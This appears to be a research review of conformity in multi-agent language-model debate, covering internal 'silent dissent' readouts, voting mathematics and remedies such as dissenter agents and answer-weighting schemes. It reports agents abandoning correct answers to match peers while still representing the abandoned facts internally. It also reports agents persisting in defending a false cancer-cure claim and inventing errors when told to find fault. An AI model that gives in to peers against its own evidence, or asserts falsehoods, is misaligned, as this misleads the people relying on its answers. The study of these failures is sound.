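The readout relies on how a language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, and the last layer's list determines the next word. An older method, the logit lens, treats an earlier layer's list as if it came from the last layer and ranks every word in the model's vocabulary as a candidate for the next word. This works poorly if the earlier layer encodes information differently from the last.

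The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the difference. For each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes in its numbers affect the last layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table J, which approximately translates that layer's list h into the last layer's terms:

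word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here norm rescales the translated list, and W converts it into one score per word. A word ranks highly if the current state generally makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. The method is approximate, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

For example, in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so in this case the model was using what the lens showed.

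Ni and Zou counted how often the bridge ranked among the top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 128,000 or more, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control. If "Spain" made the top 100 in 90% of readings and the control did in 5%, the score would be 0.85. The table shows the results for agents that gave in to their peers:

| Model | Gave in: own answer visible | Bridge score: own answer visible | Gave in: own answer hidden | Bridge score: own answer hidden |
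|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the first answer was visible, agents running on three of the four models still clearly represented the bridge to the answer they had abandoned. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 on the same cases. The highest bridge score, 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, comes from only 54 agents, because agents running on that model seldom abandoned their answers.

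An agent that can see its own earlier answer, "Madrid", could reconstruct the bridge, "Spain", from it. To test this, the researchers replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". All four models still represented the bridge, so they can compute it from the question while stating the majority's answer.

Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it also raised its conformity from 8% to 89%, so most of its apparent independence depended on seeing that answer. Hiding Llama's earlier answer lowered its conformity, so seeing an earlier answer doesn't always reduce conformity. Conformity rates may not be comparable between experiments that show agents their earlier answers and those that don't, such as the values survey by Xu and colleagues.

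### Is a represented fact a belief?

Ni and Zou call these agents "silent dissenters", but they stress that a represented premise is not a belief. Their results support this caution. Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' wrong answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the three models other than Llama, even though Spain and Italy can't both be the right country. These scores are averages, and the researchers didn't test whether individual agents represented both facts at once.

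When the bridge had to rank among the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. The test also covered a narrow selection of facts, because each model knew only 3% to 9% of the available statements well enough to be tested on them.

A low score doesn't show that an agent changed its mind. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer whatever they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero for the other models. The agents presumably didn't need to work out their own answer, so there was no bridge to find.

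The researchers artificially strengthened the bridge in agents that had given in, to test whether it could still affect the answer. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely output in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The Qwen results suggest that the abandoned premise was still usable, but the researchers chose the most effective strength after seeing the results.

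Several other parts of the project failed. A planned test with people as bridges didn't pass its preliminary checks, so the researchers never ran it. The researchers also predicted that agents would represent the bridge more strongly after answering once, but this held only for Gemma.

In unscripted debates between three copies of each model, Ni and Zou replaced each agent's stated answer with the candidate answer that ranked highest in its internal state. After one round, these "latent votes" were less accurate than ordinary votes in all four models, for example 71% against 76% for Qwen3.5-4B. Latent votes were more accurate only later, for Qwen3.6-27B, whose stated accuracy fell to 30% and then rose to 44% while its latent votes stayed between 66% and 69% correct. Conformity did not cause the drop, since of the 648 agents that had been right after the first round, 414 switched to an answer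 that no peer had given and only 2 adopted a peer's answer. Ni and Zou have no explanation for the drop.

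## Is the answer a group converges on more likely to be right?

A unanimous answer is good evidence if the agents reached it separately, but much weaker evidence if some copied others or if they all make the same mistakes. Discussion has raised accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. It tends to help when agents can learn something from one another that a vote on their first answers would miss.

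### What independent agreement is worth

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The vote is therefore right about 68% of the time. All five agents are right 7.8% of the time and all five are wrong 1.0% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right in about 88% of cases.

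If four agents copy the first, the group is always unanimous but right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. Even occasional copying makes unanimity much less reliable, because independent agents are seldom unanimous. If one group in ten copies and the other nine answer independently, more than half of unanimous groups are copiers, and a unanimous answer is right only 73% of the time.

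Voting also amplifies shared mistakes. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time and a unanimous group is right 12% of the time.

Real agents are often far from independent before they communicate. If five agents were each right on 77% of questions and their errors were unrelated, they would all be right on about 27% of questions and almost never all be wrong. The five GPT-4o agents tested by Hao and colleagues, whose majority vote was right about 77% of the time, were unanimous on nearly 80% of questions. Some of this agreement arises because questions differ in difficulty, which also makes agents fail on the same questions.

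### Why similar agents settle on the majority's view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, gave an early mathematical account of this problem. In their model, an agent first infers a "concept", roughly an interpretation of the question, and its answer then depends only on that concept. The probability of concept θ, given the question x and the peers' responses z₁ to zₙ, is proportional to

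P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

Each peer's response multiplies the odds. Suppose the question alone favors the right interpretation over a wrong one by 4 to 1, and each peer's response is twice as likely under the wrong one. Two such responses make the odds even, three favor the wrong interpretation, and five favor it by 8 to 1. This reasoning would be sound if the peers had judged independently, but the formula gives five copies of one opinion the same weight as five separate judgments.

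Estornell and Liu prove three results from this model:

- As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the group's most likely concept approaches zero.
- As the number of similar responses grows, their shared concept outweighs the other responses and the question itself.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate.

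The first two results describe what happens as groups become very large, so they don't show how firmly three or five agents would settle.

Estornell and Liu tested whether models follow a majority by showing each one 11 responses and varying how many gave a chosen answer. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B became more likely to repeat the answer as more responses gave it. Yet ordinary debate among six copies of a model beat a single copy in 15 of 16 comparisons, and it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%. Those comparisons don't include a vote on the six copies' first answers, so they can't separate the benefit of debate from the benefit of six attempts.

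### How a small bias becomes a consensus

A group can also lock into a preference that each member holds only weakly. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighboring atoms tend to line up. For a choice between two options, a simplified version is

m_next = tanh[(λ × z × m + b) / T]

m is the group's average position, which ranges from −1 (every agent picks one option) to 1 (every agent picks the other). λ is the strength of conformity, z is the number of peers each agent reads, b is the agents' own bias, and T is the randomness of their answers. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

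The model predicts that small biases grow once λz/T exceeds about 1. With λz = 2, b = 0.1 and T = 1, a group starts evenly split, and the gap between the two sides' shares grows to 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95 over five rounds, ending with about 98% of agents on one side. With T = 4, the same bias leaves the split at about 52.5% to 47.5%. In groups of realistic size, the outcome shifts gradually between these two as λz/T changes.

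Okawa tested 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B, on two tasks without right answers. In one, agents chose between the symbols O and I. In the other, they assigned sets of work tasks to a woman's or a man's name. When randomness was low, even weak biases produced near-unanimous groups.

Two more realistic tests gave similar results. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios, and at low randomness they quickly converged on US stocks. Groups of six identical agents compared answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and came to favor their own model's answers within one or two rounds. These groups agreed with human judges less than groups with more randomness did.

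However, low randomness can produce agreement without conformity. In Okawa's formula, an isolated agent (λ = 0) that picks one option 60% of the time at T = 1 picks it 98% of the time at T = 0.1. Five such agents would nearly always agree without reading one another's answers. When Okawa fitted the formula to the naming task, the GPT models had negative conformity, so individual bias may explain much of their agreement. Convergence over successive rounds is better evidence of peer influence than agreement at the end.

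### Debate as a fair game

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked whether debate improves correctness on average. They proved that under certain assumptions it does not. Their model works like an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer:

1. Each agent has a weight for every option and gives an answer with probability equal to that option's share of the total. With weights of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, an agent is right 60% of the time.
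2. After each round, an agent adds 1 to an option's weight for every agent that chose it, counting itself.
3. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, three of the five are right on average.
4. The expected new probability of a right answer is therefore (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is 60% again.

If four agents are right in a particular debate, the probability rises to 67%, and if only one is, it falls to 47%. These changes cancel out on average, so the process is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

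Step 4 requires each agent to be as likely to be right as the average of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds if all agents are identical and all read one another, but it can fail if they are arranged in a line and read only their neighbors. Step 2 makes a more important, unstated assumption that a wrong answer gains as much weight as a right one, since agents in this model count answers without checking the reasons for them.

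The theorem is about the average accuracy of individual agents, not the accuracy of the group's vote. In the urn example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 67.5% afterwards. With starting weights of 1.5 and 1, which make agents easier to sway, it falls to 65.7%. Individual agents are as accurate as before, but they are more likely to be wrong together because they have all read the same five answers. A debate that leaves each agent's average accuracy unchanged can therefore make the group more unanimous and slightly less reliable.

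Choi and colleagues tested five-agent groups on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% after two rounds of debate in which all agents read one another, and 76.9% for a vote without debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. Voting's lead over debate with Qwen depends on a set of 100 arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Without that set, voting and debate are almost level for Qwen, at 73.2% and 73.4%, but voting still leads by about 2.5 points for Llama.

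Small scoring details can reverse the comparison. With an older method of extracting answers from the text, Qwen's debates beat voting on school math problems by 75% to 67%. After Choi and colleagues told agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

As evidence for the theorem, Choi and colleagues report that agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over five rounds, though Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. A single Qwen agent solved 81% of the arithmetic problems, but agents in the first reported round averaged only 54%, which suggests that the reported rounds begin after the first exchange. If so, the largest change in accuracy came before the reported rounds, and the theorem describes those debates poorly.

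### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a vote before debate with a vote after two rounds. They tested ten teams of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B alone and in combination. The table gives accuracy before and after debate for five of the teams:

| Team | CommonsenseQA (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
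| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell for all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, for seven on MMLU and for four on the math problems of GSM8K. Many of the changes are small compared with their standard errors of about 1 to 4 points. Each test used 100 questions and five repetitions, so the larger losses of the Llama and Mistral teams are more convincing than GPT-4o-mini's 0.8-point drop.

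The type of question may explain part of the pattern. One CommonsenseQA item asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent can point to a wrong step in a calculation, but it can't prove that either of these options is wrong.

Wynn and colleagues also found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But these counts depend on how many answers were right at the start. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a tenth of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones change, the group loses eight right answers and gains only two, even though both kinds were equally likely to change. The falling votes are therefore better evidence of harm than the counts of changed answers.

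Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers didn't noticeably reduce how often this happened.

### When exchange raises accuracy

Debate can raise average accuracy if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. In the urn example, if three agents are right and two are wrong, and each right answer adds 1.5 instead of 1, an agent's probability of being right rises from 60% to (6 + 4.5)/(10 + 6.5), or about 64%. The extra weight could come from confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected correctness rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence tends to accompany right answers. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), it comes from an agent's own critique of what it has read, if that critique tends to favor the truth. Both proofs assume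 that agents have some signal of which answers are right, and this assumption has to be tested by experiment.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain from debate into three parts. Debate can rescue a right answer that only a minority gave, find a right answer that nobody gave at first, or spoil an answer the vote got right. For example, out of 100 questions, the vote might be right on 70, only a minority right on 12, and no agent right on 18. If debate rescues 6 answers, finds 1 and spoils 3, the group gains a net 4 right answers.

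One of their teams, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B chosen for their complementary strengths, gained that much on 300 questions. The first vote was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds of debate, both figures were 76.3%. The group had become more accurate, but when its vote was wrong, no agent had the right answer, so a later check of the agents' answers could not have recovered it.

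Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to reasons. They removed the stated answers from peers' reasoning and compared correct reasoning with wrong reasoning of equal length. In all four combinations of model and dataset, models favored the right answer more after reading the correct reasoning, so they didn't just count answers. But this difference would also appear if correct and wrong reasoning were equally persuasive, each toward its own conclusion, and debate improves on a vote only if correct reasoning wins more often.

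Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, provide more direct evidence of such an advantage. They gave one or more of the three agents in a debate a passage supporting a right or a wrong answer. On a commonsense test, one agent with a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from three such agents, while one agent with a false passage caused only 25% to 28% of the loss from three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, where one of the three models showed none.

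Becker and colleagues also compared debate with a vote among separate samples that had read the same mixture of passages. When no agent had read a false passage, the two methods did about equally well. When one of three agents had read one, debate was never significantly better, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse because the misinformed agent persuaded others who would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was better by up to 24 points, though Llama 3.3 70B did worse with debate on the commonsense test.

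Some of that advantage may come from extra chances to reconsider rather than from the exchange. The debaters had several turns, while each agent in the vote answered once. If all three agents have read the same false passage, none has better information to share. A fair test would also let the separate agents revise alone, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did.

The case for letting agents exchange information is clearest when each knows something the others don't. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that West City's hotels are ready. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about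 to release water. North Hill is the right choice, but the facts all four agents share favor the alternatives.

On three of these tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% afterwards. No vote on their first answers could have achieved this. But a single GPT-4.1 agent with all the facts was right 73.3% of the time. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people with all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, and single agents with all the facts 80.7%. The agents didn't know that their information differed, and they tended to settle on what they all already knew.

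Discussion therefore helped, but it stopped too early. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that pooling agents' raw information is at least as informative as combining their predictions or having ideal reasoners debate. If one agent can read all the information, a developer may not need a discussion.

Reluctance to dissent can also determine whether exchange helps. In the model from *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, the critical rate of withheld dissent is

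c* = γ / (γ + a)

γ is the net rate at which agents correct toward the right answer, and a is the rate at which they internalize a stated answer. If γ is 0.1 and a is 0.3, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold less than 25% of their dissent. If errors are easier to correct and γ rises to 0.3, the limit rises to 50%. This may help explain why studies conflict, since models and tasks can differ in all three rates.

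### When quick agreement is efficient

Stopping at a fast agreement is reasonable if another round would probably do more harm than good. Suppose a vote is right on 95 of 100 questions and a minority is right on 2 of the others. A debate that corrects one of those two but overturns 2% of the 95 right answers loses about one right answer overall. If the vote is right on only 60 and a minority is right on 25 of the others, a debate that corrects half of the 25 and overturns 2% of the 60 gains about 11. Discussion therefore helps most on questions where the first answers differ and the majority is often wrong.

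A short exchange may be enough even when the first answers need work. *Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) compared direct answering with a system that controls how long agents deliberate. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, a language model judged that 148 cases showed false consensus only with direct answering and 12 only with deliberation. Yet 98.4% of the deliberations ended after two rounds, as soon as the agents had made one required revision.

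High accuracy on similar questions is a good reason to stop early, particularly if the agents' errors are weakly related or if an outside check, such as a calculator or a software test, has confirmed the answer. The agents should also have seen all the relevant information. In the evacuation task, four agents could immediately agree on West City, each reasoning sensibly from what it knew. They would still be agreeing too soon, because the facts about the river and the dam were available within the group.

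Agreement among copies of one model is harder to judge, because more rounds among the same copies are unlikely to expose a misconception they share. The copies may have stopped too early, because nobody has checked the answer, even though further discussion among them would waste time.

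## What keeps a group from converging too early?

To keep a group from agreeing too early, a developer can add an agent that objects during the discussion, limit what the agents read, or change the rule for choosing the final answer. If the task doesn't need a single answer, the developer can have the agents talk first and then act separately. Researchers have reported gains from all of these remedies, but few of their experiments isolate the step that produced the gain.

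### An agent that objects

Wang and colleagues designed the Catfish Agent to break silent agreement. The name comes from the practice of putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving. A "moderator" agent first rates each medical question as basic, intermediate or advanced, and the rating decides how the Catfish Agent takes part:

- **Basic:** The moderator answers alone. The Catfish Agent reviews the reasoning, and the moderator may then revise the answer.
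- **Intermediate:** The Catfish Agent joins a panel of experts but gives no first diagnosis. It reads each turn and objects if it finds a logical gap, a weak reason or a diagnosis that nobody considered. If the group has settled and two objections in a row change nothing, the discussion ends.
- **Advanced:** Several teams work in sequence, each starting from the previous team's report. The Catfish Agent moves between them and chooses its own specialty, and team members have to answer its objections.

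The Catfish Agent adjusts the strength of its objections to how far the group has already agreed. If the experts start to converge on weak evidence, it gently asks them to think again. If they reach a conclusion without solid support, it asks pointed questions. It challenges their reasoning outright only when they agree quickly and uncritically.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of this design on hard MedQA questions, using GPT-4o for every agent:

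| Version | Accuracy, all questions | Silent intermediate cases | Correct among discussed intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
| In the expert teams only | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| In both places, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| In both places, adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

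The fall in silence, from 62% to 17% of intermediate cases, is too large to be chance, but part of it may be automatic if the Catfish Agent's own messages count as responses. The 14-point rise in accuracy is less certain. If each version answered 100 questions and the two runs are treated as separate samples, the margin of error is also about 14 points. The 5 points from adjusting the tone could easily be chance.

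These results don't show that more discussion caused the gain. Without the Catfish Agent, the experts reached the correct answer in only 38.5% of the 13 cases they discussed, hardly better than the 36% for all questions. With the full design, they did so in 55% of 29 cases, but these samples are too small to establish a difference. The two sets of cases also differed, since the number rated intermediate changed from run to run.

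A useful control would replace the Catfish Agent with one more ordinary expert, to test whether any extra opinion would help as much. Other ways of using more computation also helped. AFlow, which searches for a good sequence of model calls, reached 48% on these questions with GPT-4o and no designated dissenter.

The effect of an objection doesn't always last. In one of the paper's examples, a team treating a woman with diabetic kidney disease favored two similar drugs. The Catfish Agent argued for a third drug, the right one, and the team switched to it. A later team, in which the Catfish Agent chose not to object, went back to one of the first two. The moderator settled on the right drug only after the Catfish Agent objected again. In another example, the moderator kept a wrong answer despite the objection.

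### Passing on answers without the reasoning

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, took the opposite approach and removed the discussion. Their system works in five steps:

1. Three models answer the question without seeing one another's work.
2. A program reduces each response to a short record containing the answer in a standard form, the model's stated confidence and any formatting problems.
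3. The program groups equivalent answers and scores each group.
4. A coordinator, which is another call to a language model, reads the question and a summary of the scores. It doesn't see the models' reasoning. It can choose one of the answers or work out a corrected one.
5. If the coordinator rejects an answer that has very strong support, the program overrules it.

The score for an answer is

s = R × Σ [α × ρ × δ × (0.5 + c)], summed over the models that gave it

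Here α is a model's past accuracy, c is its stated confidence from 0 to 1, ρ lowers the weight of a badly formatted response, and δ lowers the weight of models that tend to agree with each other. R is the past accuracy of answers backed by exactly this combination of models. The program estimates these values beforehand using 50 to 114 questions with known answers.

Suppose two models with α = 0.5 answer 12, and a third with α = 0.8 answers 15. All three state a confidence of 0.5 and format their answers properly. The first two often agree, so their δ is 0.8, and answers that only they support have been right half the time (R = 0.5). The score for 12 is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.40. If the third model's lone answers have been right 70% of the time, the score for 15 is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. So 15 wins, although a simple majority vote would have chosen 12.

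Li and colleagues tested the system with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares it with a vote on three first answers and with a multi-round debate:

| Test | DarkForest (%) | Vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 76.8 | 71.8 | 57.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 84.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, mixed subjects | 58.4 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 39.9 | 40.4 | 35.9 |
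| FinQA, correct calculation steps | 11.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| LegalBench, legal questions | 68.0 | 65.0 | 57.6 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 30.7%" is a relative improvement on FinQA, where DarkForest scored 11.33% and the best competing method scored 8.67%, or about 34 and 26 of 300 questions.

The vote beat the debate on five of the six tests, which supports keeping first answers separate. DarkForest and the vote both do this, so DarkForest's lead over the vote has a different cause. On MATH, DarkForest scored 71.2% when it weighted all models equally and 76.8% when it weighted them by past accuracy, and removing the coordinator made no difference. Most of its lead on MATH therefore came from weighting models by past accuracy.

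Only one experiment directly tested whether hiding the reasoning helps. On GPQA, accuracy was 40.00% when the coordinator saw the score summary and 36.67% when it saw the models' full responses. If the system answered each question once, these percentages fit only a sample of 30 questions or a multiple of 30, not the full set of 198, so the difference is between one and six answers. That is weak evidence that reading full responses hurts accuracy, although the summary was clearly cheaper.

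### Choosing who reads whom

A less drastic option is to let agents read some peers but not others. *Group Perspective Matters* describes a system called DEAR that chooses which peers each agent reads after every round. For each pair of agents, DEAR calculates the cosine similarity of their conclusions and of their reasoning, rescales each value to run from 0 to 1, and averages the two. If the similarities are 0.8 for conclusions and 0.6 for reasoning, these become 0.9 and 0.8, and the pair scores 0.85.

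These scores go to two small programs. One selects which peers' responses each agent reads in the next round. The other sets how random each agent's word choice is. Both learn by trial and error from a reward for correct final answers, while the language models stay unchanged.

With Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3% on four math tests, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a majority vote. On four sets of general questions, it averaged 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for debate and 68.2% for the vote. The researchers trained DEAR on only one dataset of each type, so most of the gain carried over to unfamiliar questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DEAR beat ordinary debate by 62.6% to 49.3% on math and by 68.3% to 61.7% on other questions, but that comparison did not include a vote.

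Accuracy fell both when every agent read every other and when no agent read any, so choosing the links seems to matter. It is less clear what the program learned. Similarity can't show which of two agents is right, and embeddings can score opposite conclusions as highly similar. But the program also has each agent's identity, and each agent's persona is fixed, so some of the gain may come from learning which agents are reliable, as in DarkForest.

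### Counting earlier answers

Free-MAD, from Cui and colleagues, drops the requirement that agents end in agreement. It scores every answer given during the debate, not just those in the last round. In the first round, each agent's answer earns 20 points. In later rounds, an agent that keeps its answer adds 20 points to it, while an agent that switches takes 25 points from its old answer and gives 30 to the new one. Free-MAD divides these later additions and deductions by the round number, counting the first answers as round 1, because later answers are more likely to reflect conformity. The answer with the most points wins.

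Suppose four of five agents start with B and one with A, and two of the four then switch to A. A vote on the last round would choose A by three to two. Under Free-MAD, B starts with 80 points, loses 25 for the two agents that switch and gains 20 for the two that stay, ending at 75. A starts with 20 points, gains 30 for its two new supporters and 10 for its original one, ending at 60, so B wins.

Cui and colleagues give new answers 30 points because they treat a switch as a sign that an agent has found a better answer. Yet after one exchange, an agent that kept its answer has given it 30 points in total, while an agent that switched has given its new answer only 15, so the rule protects early answers. The rule would also have chosen B if A had been correct and the two agents had switched for good reasons.

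Free-MAD can also use an anti-conformity prompt. The prompt warns that some agents may be malicious, asks for specific errors in each peer's reasoning and forbids following the majority. Cui and colleagues tested the scoring rule and the prompt separately. These are the average accuracies over eight datasets after one exchange:

| Decision rule | Ordinary prompt (%) | Anti-conformity prompt (%) |
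|---|---|---|
| Vote on the last round | 54.06 | 55.73 |
| Score for all rounds | 61.41 | 64.43 |

The scoring rule added 7 to 9 points and the prompt only 2 to 3. On six of the datasets, the rule still added 6 to 8 points after two exchanges, while the prompt by then made almost no difference. Most datasets had only 80 questions, so the averages are more reliable than the results for individual datasets.

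The experiment needed two more baselines. Since the scoring rule favors early answers, a simple vote on the first answers might have done as well. Most teams combined Qwen2.5-72B with the much smaller and older Qwen1.5-7B, and the larger model might have done better alone.

Instructions to find errors can make agents invent them. In one of the paper's examples, a peer correctly decoded a message as "ENCRYPTED WORD", but an agent with the anti-conformity prompt called this a mistake and proposed "ENCRYPTED ENCRYPTED". Cui and colleagues also found that weaker models became resistant to correct reasoning on one set of math problems.

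### Sharing information but acting separately

Some groups don't need to agree at all. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) simulated drones responding to disasters on a 10-by-10 grid. The severity of each disaster could change, and some reports contradicted one another. In every round the agents discussed where to go, then either voted on one location for all the drones or each chose its own. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 2.

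The main measure was coverage, the share of disasters that the drones contained within two rounds of their becoming severe:

| Procedure | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Discuss, then choose separately | 0.952 |
| The same, with identical instructions for all agents | 0.892 |
| Choose separately without discussion | 0.843 |
| Choose at random | 0.754 |
| Discuss, then vote on one location | 0.679 |

The vote did worse than random choice because it sent every drone to the same place and left other disasters unattended. A fairer test would have let the group vote on a plan that sent different drones to different disasters. It is more informative to compare agents that chose separately with and without discussion. Discussion raised coverage by 0.109, so these agents could use one another's information without copying one another's choices.

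Wu and Ito also found that coverage was highest when the drones' choices differed moderately, which they describe as a benefit of partial disagreement. But two drones that go to different fires may be dividing the work rather than disagreeing. The result is a good reason not to force a common action when several actions are useful. It is weak evidence that disagreement helps with questions that have one right answer, such as a diagnosis.

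### Do more varied messages bring real revision?

Asking agents to disagree may only make their messages look more varied. Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, tested this with groups of five agents running on the same model. Each group first discussed a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, as if it were settled. After four turns, the software added an authoritative correction. Arman measured how often the groups accepted it across 310 discussions per condition.

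In the main condition, a program measured how tightly the agents' messages clustered. When they became too similar, it told the agents that they were agreeing too quickly and that each had to name a different flaw in the consensus. The table gives the share of groups that accepted the correction:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9 | 27.1 |
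| Dissent prompt when messages become too similar | 61.6 | 26.1 |
| Dissent prompt at random times | 57.4 | 27.1 |
| Fixed personas, including a skeptic | 35.8 | not tested |

After the dissent prompt, messages became more varied with both models, but only GPT-4o-mini became more likely to accept the correction. Another model labeled 160 of the responses that followed a dissent prompt. GPT-4o-mini conceded that the claim was false in 49% of its responses and defended it in a new form in 24%, while Gemini conceded in 2% and defended it in 94%. In the lemon discussions, Gemini agents disagreed about whether the cure worked through alkalinity, acidity or some other mechanism, but they all maintained that it worked.

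The prompts invited the agents to elaborate on the false claim, so the Gemini agents may have been playing along rather than persisting in a mistake. Even so, a monitoring program that tracked only similarity would have recorded a success. The result also casts doubt on using similarity to time an intervention. With GPT-4o-mini, intervening when similarity triggered it did 4.2 points better than intervening at random times, but the difference was not statistically significant.

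This is a concern for the Catfish Agent and the anti-conformity prompt, because both ask models to find fault and then rely on them to change their answers. The Catfish Agent's gains with GPT-4o may not carry over to a model that responds as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Fixed personas lowered the acceptance rate in Arman's study by 8 points, so a permanent skeptic isn't a safe substitute for occasional objections. Kong and colleagues tested thirteen kinds of intervention and found that lasting variety is hard to restore.

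DarkForest and Free-MAD's scoring rule depend less on agents' willingness to revise, because they preserve answers the agents have already given. But they can do little if every first answer contains the same mistake.

### What the remedies cost

Most of these methods use fewer tokens than a full debate but more than a simple vote:

| Remedy | Tokens and delay | What the group may lose |
|---|---|---|
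| Catfish Agent | Extra model calls on every question; more rounds when it objects | Correct answers that a mistaken objection overturns |
| DarkForest | 5,900 tokens per MMLU-Pro question, against 5,100 for a vote; one more model call | Useful details in the models' reasoning |
| DEAR | 10,900 tokens per math problem with Qwen3-8B, against 33,500 for debate and 4,500 for a vote; several rounds | Information from peers that an agent doesn't read |
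| Free-MAD | Almost no extra tokens over a debate of the same length | Good corrections that arrive late |
| Acting separately | About $5 per simulated disaster run; a discussion in every round | The ability to commit everyone to one plan |
| Arman's dissent prompt | About one prompt per discussion | Some accuracy on claims that groups already correct easily |

DarkForest and DEAR also need questions with known answers before they can start, which a developer who wants help with a new kind of problem may not have.

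Losing useful information can matter more than saving tokens. In the evacuation task, if agents passed on only answers and confidence scores, the coordinator would not receive the facts about the river and the dam, however carefully the system weighted the votes. The problem is milder in programming. DarkForest solved 84% of the HumanEval problems, while a system that let models exchange whole programs solved 86% but used almost five times as many tokens.
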